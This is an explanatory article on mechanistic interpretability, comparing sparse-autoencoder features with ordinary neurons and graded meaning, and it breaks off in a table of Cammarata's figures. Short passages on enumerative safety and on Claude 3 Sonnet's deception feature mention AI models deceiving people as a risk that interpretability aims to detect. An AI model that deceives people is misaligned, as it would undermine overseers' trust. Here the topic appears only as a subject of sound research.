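# Named Categories or Graded Meaning: The Debate over Feature Ontologies in Language Models

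## What features, names and degrees mean in a language model

Language models are neural networks that predict the next piece of a text. Training sets their weights, and no designer assigns meanings to the numbers inside them. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to work out what those numbers represent, and its researchers disagree about what the basic parts are. Some hold that a model's internal states divide into units that a person can name, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "text in French". Others hold that meaning varies continuously within the model and that any list of names divides it arbitrarily.

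The debate intensified in October 2026, when Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that a network's own neurons can be interpreted as they are. In November, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) published measurements in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Shone and Dunlap (2026) added *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* the same month, from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. The companies published these preliminary results themselves, without peer review, and Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis.

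### From tokens to neurons

A model first splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Lee (2024), in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, compares these vectors to longitude and latitude. Just as two numbers fix a point on the earth's surface, a few thousand fix a point in an imaginary space where "cat" lies close to "dog".

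The model then passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an output from the current vector and adds it back, so every token has a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, while multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token. All the numbers it computes along the way are its activations.

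A neuron, in this debate, is one hidden unit of an MLP layer. There are a lot of them. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers with 12,288 neurons each, or 442,368 in total, by the count of the anonymous website *Neuron Persona Library*. In many current models the neurons follow a design with the name SwiGLU, which Yeh (2026), in *SwiGLU*, describes as standard in frontier systems. Such a neuron has three weight vectors: a gate vector g, an "up" vector u and an output vector w. Given the input x from the residual stream, it computes

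a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

and adds a × w to the residual stream. The dot in g·x stands for the dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes large negative ones to nearly zero, so it behaves like a gate. If g·x is 3 and u·x is −2, the gate is open and the activation comes out at about −5.7. If g·x is −6 instead, the gate is all but shut and the activation is about 0.03.

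The activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. A positive activation adds w to the stream and a negative one adds −w, which pushes the model's prediction the opposite way. Shone and Dunlap give an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, where neuron 2760 in layer 28 promotes the token "John" when its activation is negative. Positive and negative activations may also occur on quite different texts. Cammarata therefore counts each sign as a separate unit, called a neuron pole, and his headline figures are about poles.

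### Directions

A combination of neurons might also represent a meaning. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a beginner's guide, uses the example of a model with only three neurons. A researcher averages the neurons' activations for cats in various contexts and gets 0.8, 0 and 0.35. If each neuron is one axis of a space, these numbers define the "cat" direction in that space. The researcher can then measure how much "cat" is in a new state by adding 0.8 times the first neuron's activation to 0.35 times the third's. A direction in this sense is a weighted sum of neurons, and a single neuron is the special case in which all the weights but one are zero.

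The residual stream also has directions. Lee describes the classic demonstration with word vectors, in which subtracting the vector for France from the vector for Paris and adding the vector for Italy gives a result close to the vector for Rome. The difference between a country and its capital acts as a direction that can be applied to other countries.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper mostly by Anthropic researchers, gives the standard reason for expecting single neurons to be special among all these possible directions. If we apply a random invertible linear transformation to a space of word vectors and undo it in the weights that come next, the model stays exactly the same, but each coordinate now has different content. There was therefore no reason to expect the original coordinates to mean anything. This doesn't work inside an MLP layer, because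 the nonlinear function acts on every neuron separately and a rotation would change what it computes. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues call the neurons a privileged basis, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

"Feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and wrote with one in mind, roughly that a feature is a property of the input for which a sufficiently large network would have a dedicated neuron. Here, a feature means a property that the model represents and uses, which leaves open what kind of unit carries it.

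### Superposition with three arrows

Many neurons appear to have several unrelated meanings, a property called polysemanticity. The explanation that shaped most of the research after 2022 is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions.

The smallest interesting case has three features and two dimensions. Draw three arrows of length 1 from the centre of a circle, 120 degrees apart:

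- feature 1 points to (1, 0)
- feature 2 points to (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3 points to (−0.5, −0.87)

The stored point for a state is the sum of the arrows of the features present. Taking the dot product of that point with a feature's arrow reads the feature back. Any two different arrows have a dot product of −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees.

If only feature 1 is present, the readings are 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for each of the other two. A ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these readings into 1, 0 and 0. This recovers the original values exactly, even though three features share two dimensions.

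When features 1 and 2 are both present, the stored point is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The ReLU changes the −1 to 0, but the two features that are present have readings at half strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel, so the stored point is the origin and every reading is zero.

So the scheme is worthwhile only when features rarely occur together. If each of the three features is present on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, then about 1% of the tokens that have any of them have more than one. If each is present on half of all tokens, that share is 57%.

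An alternative to the three arrows is to give features 1 and 2 a dimension each, drop feature 3 and always guess its average. If features are either on or off and each is on with probability p, dropping one gives an average squared error of p(1 − p) per token. The three arrows give a squared error of 0 when one feature is on, 0.5 when two are and 3 when all three are, which averages 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The two methods have equal error at p = 1/3, and at p = 0.01 the arrows' error is about 65 times smaller.

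Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn such arrangements in training. They trained networks to compress 20 features into 5 dimensions and then reconstruct them. A purely linear network kept the five most important features and lost the rest. A network with a ReLU at the end did the same when features were common, but stored extra features once they were rare, at first in pairs of exactly opposite arrows and then in other shapes. For three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions, the equilateral triangle is the best arrangement. A real model has thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for a very large number of arrows almost at right angles to each other, so the interference between any two can be far smaller than one half. This doesn't show that real models use that room, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much carries over from their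 toy models.

The triangle also shows how polysemantic neurons could arise. If the horizontal axis is a neuron, its activation rises for feature 1 and falls for features 2 and 3, so a researcher who looks only at that neuron finds it responding to three features that may be unrelated. But superposition is one hypothesis about the cause of polysemantic neurons, which can also occur without it. If two features lie on the diagonals between the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though the features are orthogonal and a 45-degree rotation would align each feature with its own neuron.

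### What a sparse autoencoder does

If superposition is real, a researcher would like to have the list of arrows. The main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its usual form is

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

Here x is an activation vector from the language model. The matrix E is the encoder. Together with the offsets b and c, it turns x into a code f, a long list of non-negative numbers, often many times longer than x. The matrix D is the dictionary. Each of its columns is a direction, and the SAE rebuilds x by adding up the columns in the amounts that f gives. The rebuilt vector is x̂. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise

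‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total size of the code, which drives most entries to exactly zero, so each state is a sum of a few columns from a large dictionary. Researchers fix the columns at length 1 because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the code and lengthening the columns. Some versions drop the penalty and instead allow only a fixed number of non-zero entries. A transcoder is similar, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing one set of activations.

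Once the SAE is trained, a researcher picks an entry of the code, collects the texts on which it is large, and tries to say what they have in common. That entry, with its column, is a learned feature. The formula rewards rebuilding activations from few pieces and includes nothing about names or meaning. Researchers hope that these pieces will be the ones the model itself uses.

They need not be. In the example with three arrows, features 1 and 2 are both present at the point (0.5, 0.87). A dictionary of three arrows can write this point as 1, 1, 0, with a penalty of 2λ. Because the point is at distance 1 from the centre, a fourth column aimed straight at it could write it with a single nonzero entry, with a penalty of only λ. Given a spare column and enough such cases, the objective favours using that column for "1 and 2 together". The researcher also chooses λ and the length of the code,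 and different choices give different lists.

### Degree, location and name

People in this debate often move between three properties as if each implied the others. The first is whether a quantity is graded or simply present or absent. The second is whether one neuron carries it or many carry it jointly. The third is whether it has a short name that lets a person predict when the unit is active or what it does.

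A graded property can have a clear, non-arbitrary name, as temperature does. A model that processes a weather report may well represent how warm it is, and 5, 15 and 30 degrees differ only in amount. Being inside quotation marks is not graded, because a token either is or isn't inside them. The activations are decimal numbers in both cases, so a neuron that can output both 2.3 and 4.1 doesn't necessarily represent something graded. It does so only if the difference between those values stands for a difference in degree.

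Degree also comes in two kinds, intensity and gradual change in meaning. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal lab notes, corrects the definition of a feature in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which had combined the claim that a feature is a single direction with the claim that features behave linearly, so that they add up and scale. The notes keep only the second claim. A linear feature can then be a manifold, a curve or surface in activation space along which a represented quantity varies smoothly. Moving outward from the centre along a ray makes the feature more intense without changing its meaning, while moving to a neighbouring ray changes the meaning. For temperature, the length of the vector might represent how much the passage is about the weather, and its angle how warm the weather is. The notes use the days of the week as an example. If a model represents midnight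 on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence for one continuous feature rather than seven separate but related ones.

Where a feature is located in the network is independent of whether it has a name or comes in degrees. "Dog" could be a direction to which several hundred neurons each contribute a little, with no single dog neuron. The feature would be distributed but still have a simple name. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) measured location in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They trained simple classifiers, or probes, to detect a feature from the activations of only k neurons, and varied k. If the probe does as well with one neuron as with a hundred, the feature is local for the purpose of detection.

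The reverse case is a single neuron that is hard to name. It is completely local and may respond to one coherent thing, but there may be no word for that thing. In a passage that *I Can See Everything* reproduces, Cammarata describes a neuron that tracks the righteousness somebody feels when a cheap purchase turns out to work better than the expensive alternative. It's debatable whether a description that long counts as a short name. Sometimes a word exists but the observer doesn't know it. Someone who doesn't play chess would think a neuron for zugzwang, the predicament in which every available move makes things worse, responded to a random collection of positions.

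Separating the three properties rules out some quick arguments on both sides. A continuous quantity can still have a name, and Shone and Dunlap insist that facts can be distributed across many neurons but still readable. Even if every neuron had a one-word label, that wouldn't show that the labels capture the degrees.

### The positions

A feature ontology is a full account of what a model's states are made of. Giving one requires choosing the units, specifying when each is present and how strongly, and naming them. There are four main proposals.

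- Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, take the nameable units to be directions, far more numerous than the neurons, which a sparse autoencoder can extract. The individual neuron is the wrong place to look, because superposition has mixed several features into it.
- Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues hold that the model's own neurons are already meaningful units with a few describable jobs each, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, defend neurons as a basis no less sparse than an SAE's. A researcher can then study the network directly, without training a second one to translate it.
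- Defenders of graded meaning hold that what a model represents lies on continuous curves and surfaces, and that context shifts where a given state falls on them. A list of names marks some points along the way, and a different list could have marked others with equal right.
- A further group trains separate models to describe a whole activation vector in ordinary sentences. The description can be as long and as particular as the state requires, and nobody has to fix a list of units beforehand.

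## The case for nameable features found by sparse autoencoders

Researchers who favour sparse autoencoders (SAEs) point out that the number of possible states grows so fast with the size of a model that nobody could inspect them one by one. Bricken and colleagues see no way to understand these states unless they break up into parts that a person can study separately. The linear representation hypothesis suggests that they do, since it holds that a model represents each meaningful concept as a direction in its activation space. If that is right, and superposition hides these directions, an SAE should be able to recover them from the activations alone, and a person can then name them.

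In the strong version of this view, everything the model represents is a nameable feature, so a complete dictionary would describe every state. In the weak version, many of the things it represents are nameable features, but not necessarily all. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes an ambition called enumerative safety, in which researchers list all of a model's features and use the list to guarantee that it won't behave dangerously, for instance by deceiving people. This requires the strong version, because one missing feature could invalidate the guarantee. The weak version is enough for finding and removing a particular feature.

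### Neurons in a vision model

The programme began with image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions. This is close to the strong version, and they called it speculative. They modelled their three claims about networks on Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

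Their evidence came from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They judged its neurons by hand over thousands of hours, without training a dictionary. Their most careful example is a family of curve detectors, neurons in an early layer that each respond to curved edges at a particular orientation, with a radius of about 60 pixels. When the researchers generated images to activate one of these neurons as strongly as possible, they got curves. When they rotated a photograph that activated it, its activation faded and the neuron for the next orientation became active. They also worked out a method for detecting curves from the weights, then used that method to set the weights of a replacement by hand. The replacement behaved much like the original. These tests set a demanding standard of evidence, but they cover only a handful of neurons.

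Other neurons were harder to name, such as one that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Defenders of neurons have since reinterpreted this example. Neurons with several meanings make the weights hard to interpret, because if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the one weight between them represents 25 possible connections.

InceptionV1 also provides evidence of how neurons come to respond to unrelated things. One layer has a neuron for cars, which responds to windows above wheels. The next layer has no car neuron and instead spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. So the network had separated cars from dogs before it mixed them. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons.

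They still thought the typical neuron was understandable. The idea that neurons are the wrong place to look for features gained acceptance later, in work on language models, after Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition arises in toy networks.

As an alternative to unmixing the features after training, Bricken and colleagues tried training a network without superposition, but its neurons were still polysemantic. They explain why using a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. Its input is one of four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but splits its prediction evenly among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln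 2, or about 0.69. Training to predict the next token therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even without superposition.

The argument poses a small problem for the SAE programme, because a neuron that is simply on for both A and B doesn't distinguish between them, and no dictionary could recover the distinction from that neuron alone. SAEs can help only if the model represents the distinction somewhere in its activations.

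### The first dictionaries

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open language models. In their main comparison, the dictionary had twice as many features as the stream has dimensions, or 1,024 for Pythia-70M.

An automated test from OpenAI measures nameability. GPT-4 reads five text fragments on which a feature is strongly active and writes a description of the feature. GPT-3.5 then uses the description to predict the feature's activation on each token of ten other fragments, half of which activate the feature strongly and half of which are random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Among the first five features in one dictionary, one that GPT-4 described as the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55. Another, described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored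 −0.11, so its description did not help GPT-3.5 predict the activations.

In the early layers, the SAE's directions scored well above four alternatives on average over 150 features: the stream's own coordinates, random directions, and the directions from two older statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). By layer 4 the SAE scored about the same as ICA, and in the last layer it had hardly any advantage. These results support the weak version more for early layers than for late ones.

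The residual stream result is weak evidence about neurons, though, because the residual stream, unlike an MLP layer, has no privileged basis. Cunningham and colleagues found its coordinates no more interpretable than random directions. Their results for MLP layers, which do contain neurons, were mixed. Many learned features scored higher than the neurons, but so many others never activated that some dictionaries with twice as many features as the layer had neurons had fewer usable features than neurons.

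Bricken and colleagues properly compared features with neurons in a much simpler model, which has one layer with 512 MLP neurons. They collected 8 billion activation vectors from these neurons and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on them, concentrating on one with 4,096.

One of the researchers scored features and neurons without knowing which was which. He rated how confident he was in an explanation, how well it fitted the activating texts and the effects on the output, and how specific it was. He sampled from the whole range of activation, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning if you only look at the strongest examples. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't even form a hypothesis about it. The median sample from a feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

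This is a large gap, but it rests on 162 features and neurons scored by one rater, who was an author. A larger automated test gave a less dramatic result. Claude, Anthropic's language model, read a unit's description and judged whether the unit makes a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where chance was 50%. Before either test, the team had set aside 460 of the 4,096 features, which were almost never active. These results again support the weak version of the claim, that a typical active feature in this model was easier to name than a typical neuron.

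### One feature in detail

The best documented feature in that dictionary is for Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script, but they make up 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 25% when the feature is barely active and 98% when its activation is above 5, so the name fits strong activations very well and weak ones poorly. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the general pattern may occur because a learned direction lies at a slight angle to the one the model uses.

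The feature is also inactive on some Arabic text. In five examples, it wasn't active on the prefix "al-" ("the"), but another Arabic feature was.

No single neuron matches the Arabic script feature. Bricken and colleagues looked for neurons with Arabic script among their 20 most strongly activating examples. They found only one, and only one of its 20 examples contained Arabic. The feature's direction has weights of magnitude at least 0.1 on 27 different neurons. The neuron whose activation follows the feature most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Superposition would predict this, since a text is rarely in two languages at once and languages can therefore share neurons with little interference. A researcher who looked only at neurons would probably never have noticed that the model represents Arabic script separately.

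Bricken and colleagues then trained a second model on the same data from a different random start, and gave it its own dictionary. The closest feature in that dictionary has a correlation of 0.91 with the original Arabic feature, so the Arabic feature isn't an accident of one training run. They conjecture that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries only summarise. That would be the strong version of the case for nameable features, and it is in tension with later findings that dictionaries can be unstable. Bricken and colleagues remain neutral on whether models really consist of features or features are only a convenient description.

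### A production model

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether these results would hold in a large model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then in commercial use. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

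The features were more abstract than the ones in small models. The largest dictionary had one for the Golden Gate Bridge and another for research on brains and minds. Other features responded to sarcasm or to errors in code. Many responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the SAEs were trained only on text. A feature that responds to both the words "Golden Gate Bridge" and a photograph of the bridge seems unlikely to be tracking only spelling.

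To check names more systematically, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model from the same company, compare a feature's description with the texts on which it was active. Opus rated each match from 0, for a description irrelevant to the text, to 3, for one that cleanly identifies it. These ratings measure specificity, the share of firings that fit the label, but not how often a feature fails to fire when it should. Templeton and colleagues chose these features because they were easy to interpret, and don't present them as typical.

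The evidence for the strong version is weaker. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million in use. Templeton and colleagues regard even this set as incomplete. They also found that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries to get their own features. So if a researcher finds no feature for a dangerous concept, the model may lack the concept or the dictionary may be too small, and enumerative safety would require knowing which.

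### From names to computation

The fit between a feature's name and the texts that activate it is only a correlation. The activations might reflect a regularity in the text that the model doesn't use, and dictionaries for models with random weights also contain some nameable features. Proponents can answer this by changing a feature and checking whether the output changes as its name suggests. An SAE trains on activations without information about what later parts of the model do with them, so any such agreement can't have come from its training.

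Bricken and colleagues made two such changes to the Arabic feature. They first subtracted it from the activations and let the rest of the model run as usual. The model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, and the only tokens it predicted better were punctuation marks that other scripts also use. They then gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, which have an obvious continuation, and held the feature at the highest value they had observed. With features held high like this, the model generated text that matched the features' labels.

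Cunningham and colleagues found similar effects in Pythia. Removing a feature for apostrophes mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token, as expected from words like "let's". They also studied sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the model should supply "Bob". They replaced feature values with those from the same sentence with "Vanessa" instead of "Bob", and measured how far the predictions moved towards those for the new sentence. They needed to change fewer SAE features than PCA directions to produce the same shift.

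Templeton and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature and three others, they set out to show that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active and that changing the activation produces relevant behaviour. They report that features, including ones for deception and bias, can be used to steer the model in ways that match their names. They also warn against reading much into the existence of a deception feature, since a model can represent the concept of lying without telling lies.

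These experiments are evidence that the model is sensitive to the directions, but they don't fully settle whether it normally computes with them. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that an edit can change an answer through a mechanism the model doesn't use without the edit.

### A circuit with named parts

A circuit is a set of connected components in a network that carries out some task. If features are the units of computation, we should be able to follow a calculation from one named feature to the next. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) did this in Pythia-70M, using SAEs for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activations have dimensions.

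They first asked people how interpretable the units were. Each rater saw the tokens on which a unit was most active, the tokens whose probability changed most when the researchers removed it, and a series of example texts with darker shading for higher activation. The rater then wrote a description and gave the unit a score from 0 to 100. The mean scores were:

| Units | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
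| Chosen at random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Most important for subject-verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Most important for classifying biographies | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Features that matter for a task were easier to interpret than random ones, but whether a neuron mattered for the task made little difference to how easy it was to interpret. You would expect this if models used nameable features to perform tasks.

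Marks and colleagues call the raters crowdworkers, but they were machine learning researchers with an interest in AI safety, recruited from a Slack channel. They scored how interpretable a unit seemed to them, and nobody tested whether their descriptions predicted anything. A bigger problem is that "neuron" in this study means a coordinate of any of the model's activations, including those of the residual stream and the attention outputs. There is much less reason to expect residual stream and attention coordinates to be meaningful than MLP neurons, so the left-hand column probably makes neurons look worse than they are.

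To find the circuit, Marks and colleagues used pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Let m be the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is", and let a be the activation of some feature. The feature's indirect effect is

IE = m(first input, with a set to its value on the second input) − m(first input)

A feature for plural subjects should have a large positive effect in this example, because setting it to its plural value makes "are" more likely even though the text still has one teacher. Rerunning the model for every feature would take too long, so the researchers estimated each effect by multiplying the change in a by the slope of m with respect to a, averaged over ten points between the two values. They kept the features with the largest effects and estimated the effects of the connections between them in a similar way.

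In a test sentence that begins "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb has to agree with "athlete", although "managers" is closer. In the circuit for this construction, some features detect that the subject is singular, and two pathways lead from them. One promotes singular verbs in general. In the other, features detect the start of the relative clause, and attention moves the information about the subject to the end of that clause, where other features promote the right verb form. The circuit for phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars" shares over 85% of its features with this one, so the model seems to use one mechanism for both constructions.

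The explanation is readable but partial. To keep labelling manageable, Marks and colleagues limited the circuit for the relative clause to 86 components. When they set everything else to its average value, the circuit recovered 21% of the model's performance. They report better results across all four kinds of sentence they studied, with fewer than 100 components explaining most of the performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. But some of those components are error terms, each combining everything an SAE failed to reconstruct at one point in the network. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that error terms can't be compared fairly with neurons, and performance fell sharply when they removed the error terms in the residual stream.

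"Sparse Feature Circuits" tests whether the names are useful in an experiment with biographies. A classifier was trained to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender predicted the profession perfectly, and it learned to rely on gender. On a balanced test set, it got the profession right 61.9% of the time, while its answers matched gender 87.4% of the time. A person then inspected the features in its circuit and removed the ones that seemed irrelevant to the job. These included a feature that responded to female-related words in women's biographies and made words like "husband" more likely, but not one that responded to "RN" and "nurse". Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and agreement with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance.

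The researchers couldn't do the same with neurons, because they couldn't tell what the neurons were for. Instead, they used the balanced data to choose which neurons to remove. Even with this advantage, accuracy reached only 75.5%. Choosing SAE features from the balanced data gave 88.5%, the same as choosing them by reading. For this task, the names were about as useful as the missing labels would have been. This is good evidence for the weak version, though it comes from a very small model and gender is an easy signal to recognise.

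### The defence in 2026

Lamsiyah and colleagues, who reviewed 138 studies of SAEs, separate several claims that the early papers tended to make together. These claims are that an SAE recovers the structure that is really there, that its features have accurate descriptions, that the model computes with those features, and that they are useful for some task. Evidence for one claim isn't automatically evidence for another. For example, a feature can be useful for controlling a model even if the account of its role is wrong.

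The case for SAEs' usefulness has weakened somewhat, because researchers who already know what to look for can often use a simpler method. One benchmark in the survey tests how well a method can make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. Researchers subtracted the average activations for one group of texts from those for another, then steered the model with the resulting direction. This scored 84.5 out of 100 when they used residual stream activations and 42.3 when they used SAE features. The two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap, but the result gives little reason to prefer an SAE for this task.

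The better argument for SAEs now is that they can find features nobody thought to look for. An SAE's dictionary can be learned without a target, whereas computing an average difference requires two groups of texts, chosen to differ in something somebody has already thought of. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept that a reusable vocabulary of features can support exploration beyond any task fixed in advance. In the biography experiment, for example, the person removing features didn't need to know beforehand that gender was the problem.

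Defenders can also answer a common complaint about steering experiments, that replacing a model's activations with an SAE's imperfect reconstruction does damage of its own. If z is the original code, z′ the edited one and D the dictionary, a researcher can leave the original activation h in place and add only the difference:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct then stays in the model. This makes the effect of an edit easier to interpret, but the part the SAE missed remains unnamed.

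Other researchers have changed the dictionaries. Some newer SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each feature, because the usual penalty tends to shrink activations. Others arrange features in nested levels of detail, or replace single directions with subspaces and manifolds. Using subspaces and manifolds gives up part of the original claim, because a feature no longer has to be one direction with one name. It fits better with the weak version, on which directions are just one common kind of feature.

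The argument from discovery applies to any large set of units that people can interpret, not only SAE features. A model's own neurons would qualify if they turned out to be interpretable after all.

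## The case that ordinary neurons already have names

Cammarata thinks that neurons are interpretable and that researchers gave up on them too early. His own work contributed to this. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, which made polysemantic neurons famous, and in 2023 he started a project at OpenAI that found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its loosest measure.

In his essay of 15 October 2026, Cammarata describes two approaches. Researchers can experiment directly on the network's own neurons and connections, or they can assume that there is a hidden list of features and train a second model, such as an SAE, to extract it. The second approach makes sense if the network is a knot, meaning that it has folded unrelated things together in one of many almost equally good ways. Which things share a neuron would then be an accident, and studying the neuron would tell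 you almost nothing. Cammarata argues that researchers, including himself, misread the evidence for the knot.

He lists five reasons why a neuron may seem to have several meanings, in a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi. The tools for looking at the neuron may be too weak, or people may use them to write bad explanations. The network may have learned poorly because of its architecture or training data. The neuron may have branched out into related meanings, which he calls recursive generalization. The fifth reason is superposition, which he thinks is rare enough to ignore when studying a network.

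### Cats, cars and V shapes

The most famous polysemantic neuron, 4e:55 in the image model InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata had seen its images hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds wondering what single thing they might show. He decided it was a V shape, which appears in both the pointed face of a cat and the front of a car seen at an angle.

It is easy to find something that two pictures have in common, so the other cases matter more. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to a bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner, and that round shapes inhibit it. Nobody who thought of it as a "cats and cars" neuron would have expected it to respond to the pool table. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron doesn't fire for a dobermann's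 face or a snail's shell.

Head Topics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V as an underlying feature. The new name therefore explains why the old ones belong together but doesn't replace them. *Zoom In* also mentioned cat legs, which fit the V less obviously.

Cammarata also rejects the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition, in which a car detector feeds into neurons that mostly detect dogs, as an example of superposition. If the network were storing "car" across those neurons, later neurons should recover it. Cammarata says that none do, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure for superposition. He has since found more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose common to cars, dogs and other objects. Neurons like these would explain why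 a car detector feeds into what looks like a dog detector.

His most useful experiment for separating the explanations was retraining InceptionV1. When he and his colleagues first studied the model, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. He then trained it with other researchers' architectural improvements for helping deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same. By his count, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons became easily interpretable. If a shortage of neurons had been the only reason the original layer was hard to interpret, this shouldn't have happened, because the new model has no more neurons.

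Cammarata also trained versions of the model across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons leads to superposition, neurons in the small versions should mix more unrelated things. He found that they had broader meanings instead. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one would have separate neurons for specific cars. This is fairly direct evidence against superposition as the cause of the mixing in this model, although it rests on Cammarata's own judgement of what is easily interpretable. The model is also an image classifier, and language models have to represent many more kinds of thing.

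### How a neuron branches

Cammarata compares recursive generalization to a branch that sprouts smaller branches. His main example from a language model is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", which contains those letters, and later "do it yourself", which "diy" abbreviates. Each step looks reasonable to someone who watched the neuron develop, but a researcher who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it had two unrelated meanings, because "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy".

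The idea goes back to a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper that Cammarata worked on before he had watched neurons develop during training. He has since done so, and says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. When he retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture and followed the least legible neurons he could find, even those were growing to cover adjacent concepts.

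Under superposition, a network puts features on the same neuron because they rarely occur together, so they needn't be related, and another training run could just as well have paired them differently. Recursive generalization instead predicts that each new meaning is connected to one the neuron already had.

The inputs that activate a neuron can share a connection that most readers would miss. In a frontier language model, Cammarata found a neuron that mostly fired on "pr", but also on Bengali text and on web addresses containing Base64, a code that writes data as strings of letters and digits. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. But when he decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words (in Base64, for instance, "pro" becomes "cHJv"), and so did the Bengali text once translated.

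A determined observer can connect almost anything. If three or four short steps are allowed, many random pairs of concepts would pass as a branching family. Watching the meanings appear in order during training reduces this problem, because the intermediate steps then have to exist in the network as well as in the observer's head. The essay's examples can't establish how often a search for a common thread would succeed on an arbitrary mixture.

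Bricken and colleagues showed with their four-context example that training can favour a neuron with two unrelated meanings even without superposition. Ruling out superposition for a neuron therefore doesn't show that its meanings are related.

### Counting the jobs

From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with minor related ones. (A neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles.) About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

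Even 2–4% is a lot of poles. Qwen3-8B, a smaller related model, has 884,736 poles, two for each of its 442,368 neurons, so the same share would leave about 18,000 to 35,000 unexplained.

It is tempting to compare the 90% with the 1.7% from 2023, but thezvi warns that they don't measure the same thing. Cammarata's various figures differ in both the model and the question:

| Model | What he counted | Share |
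|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, in 2023 | Neurons that were interpretable by an automated measure | about 1.7% |
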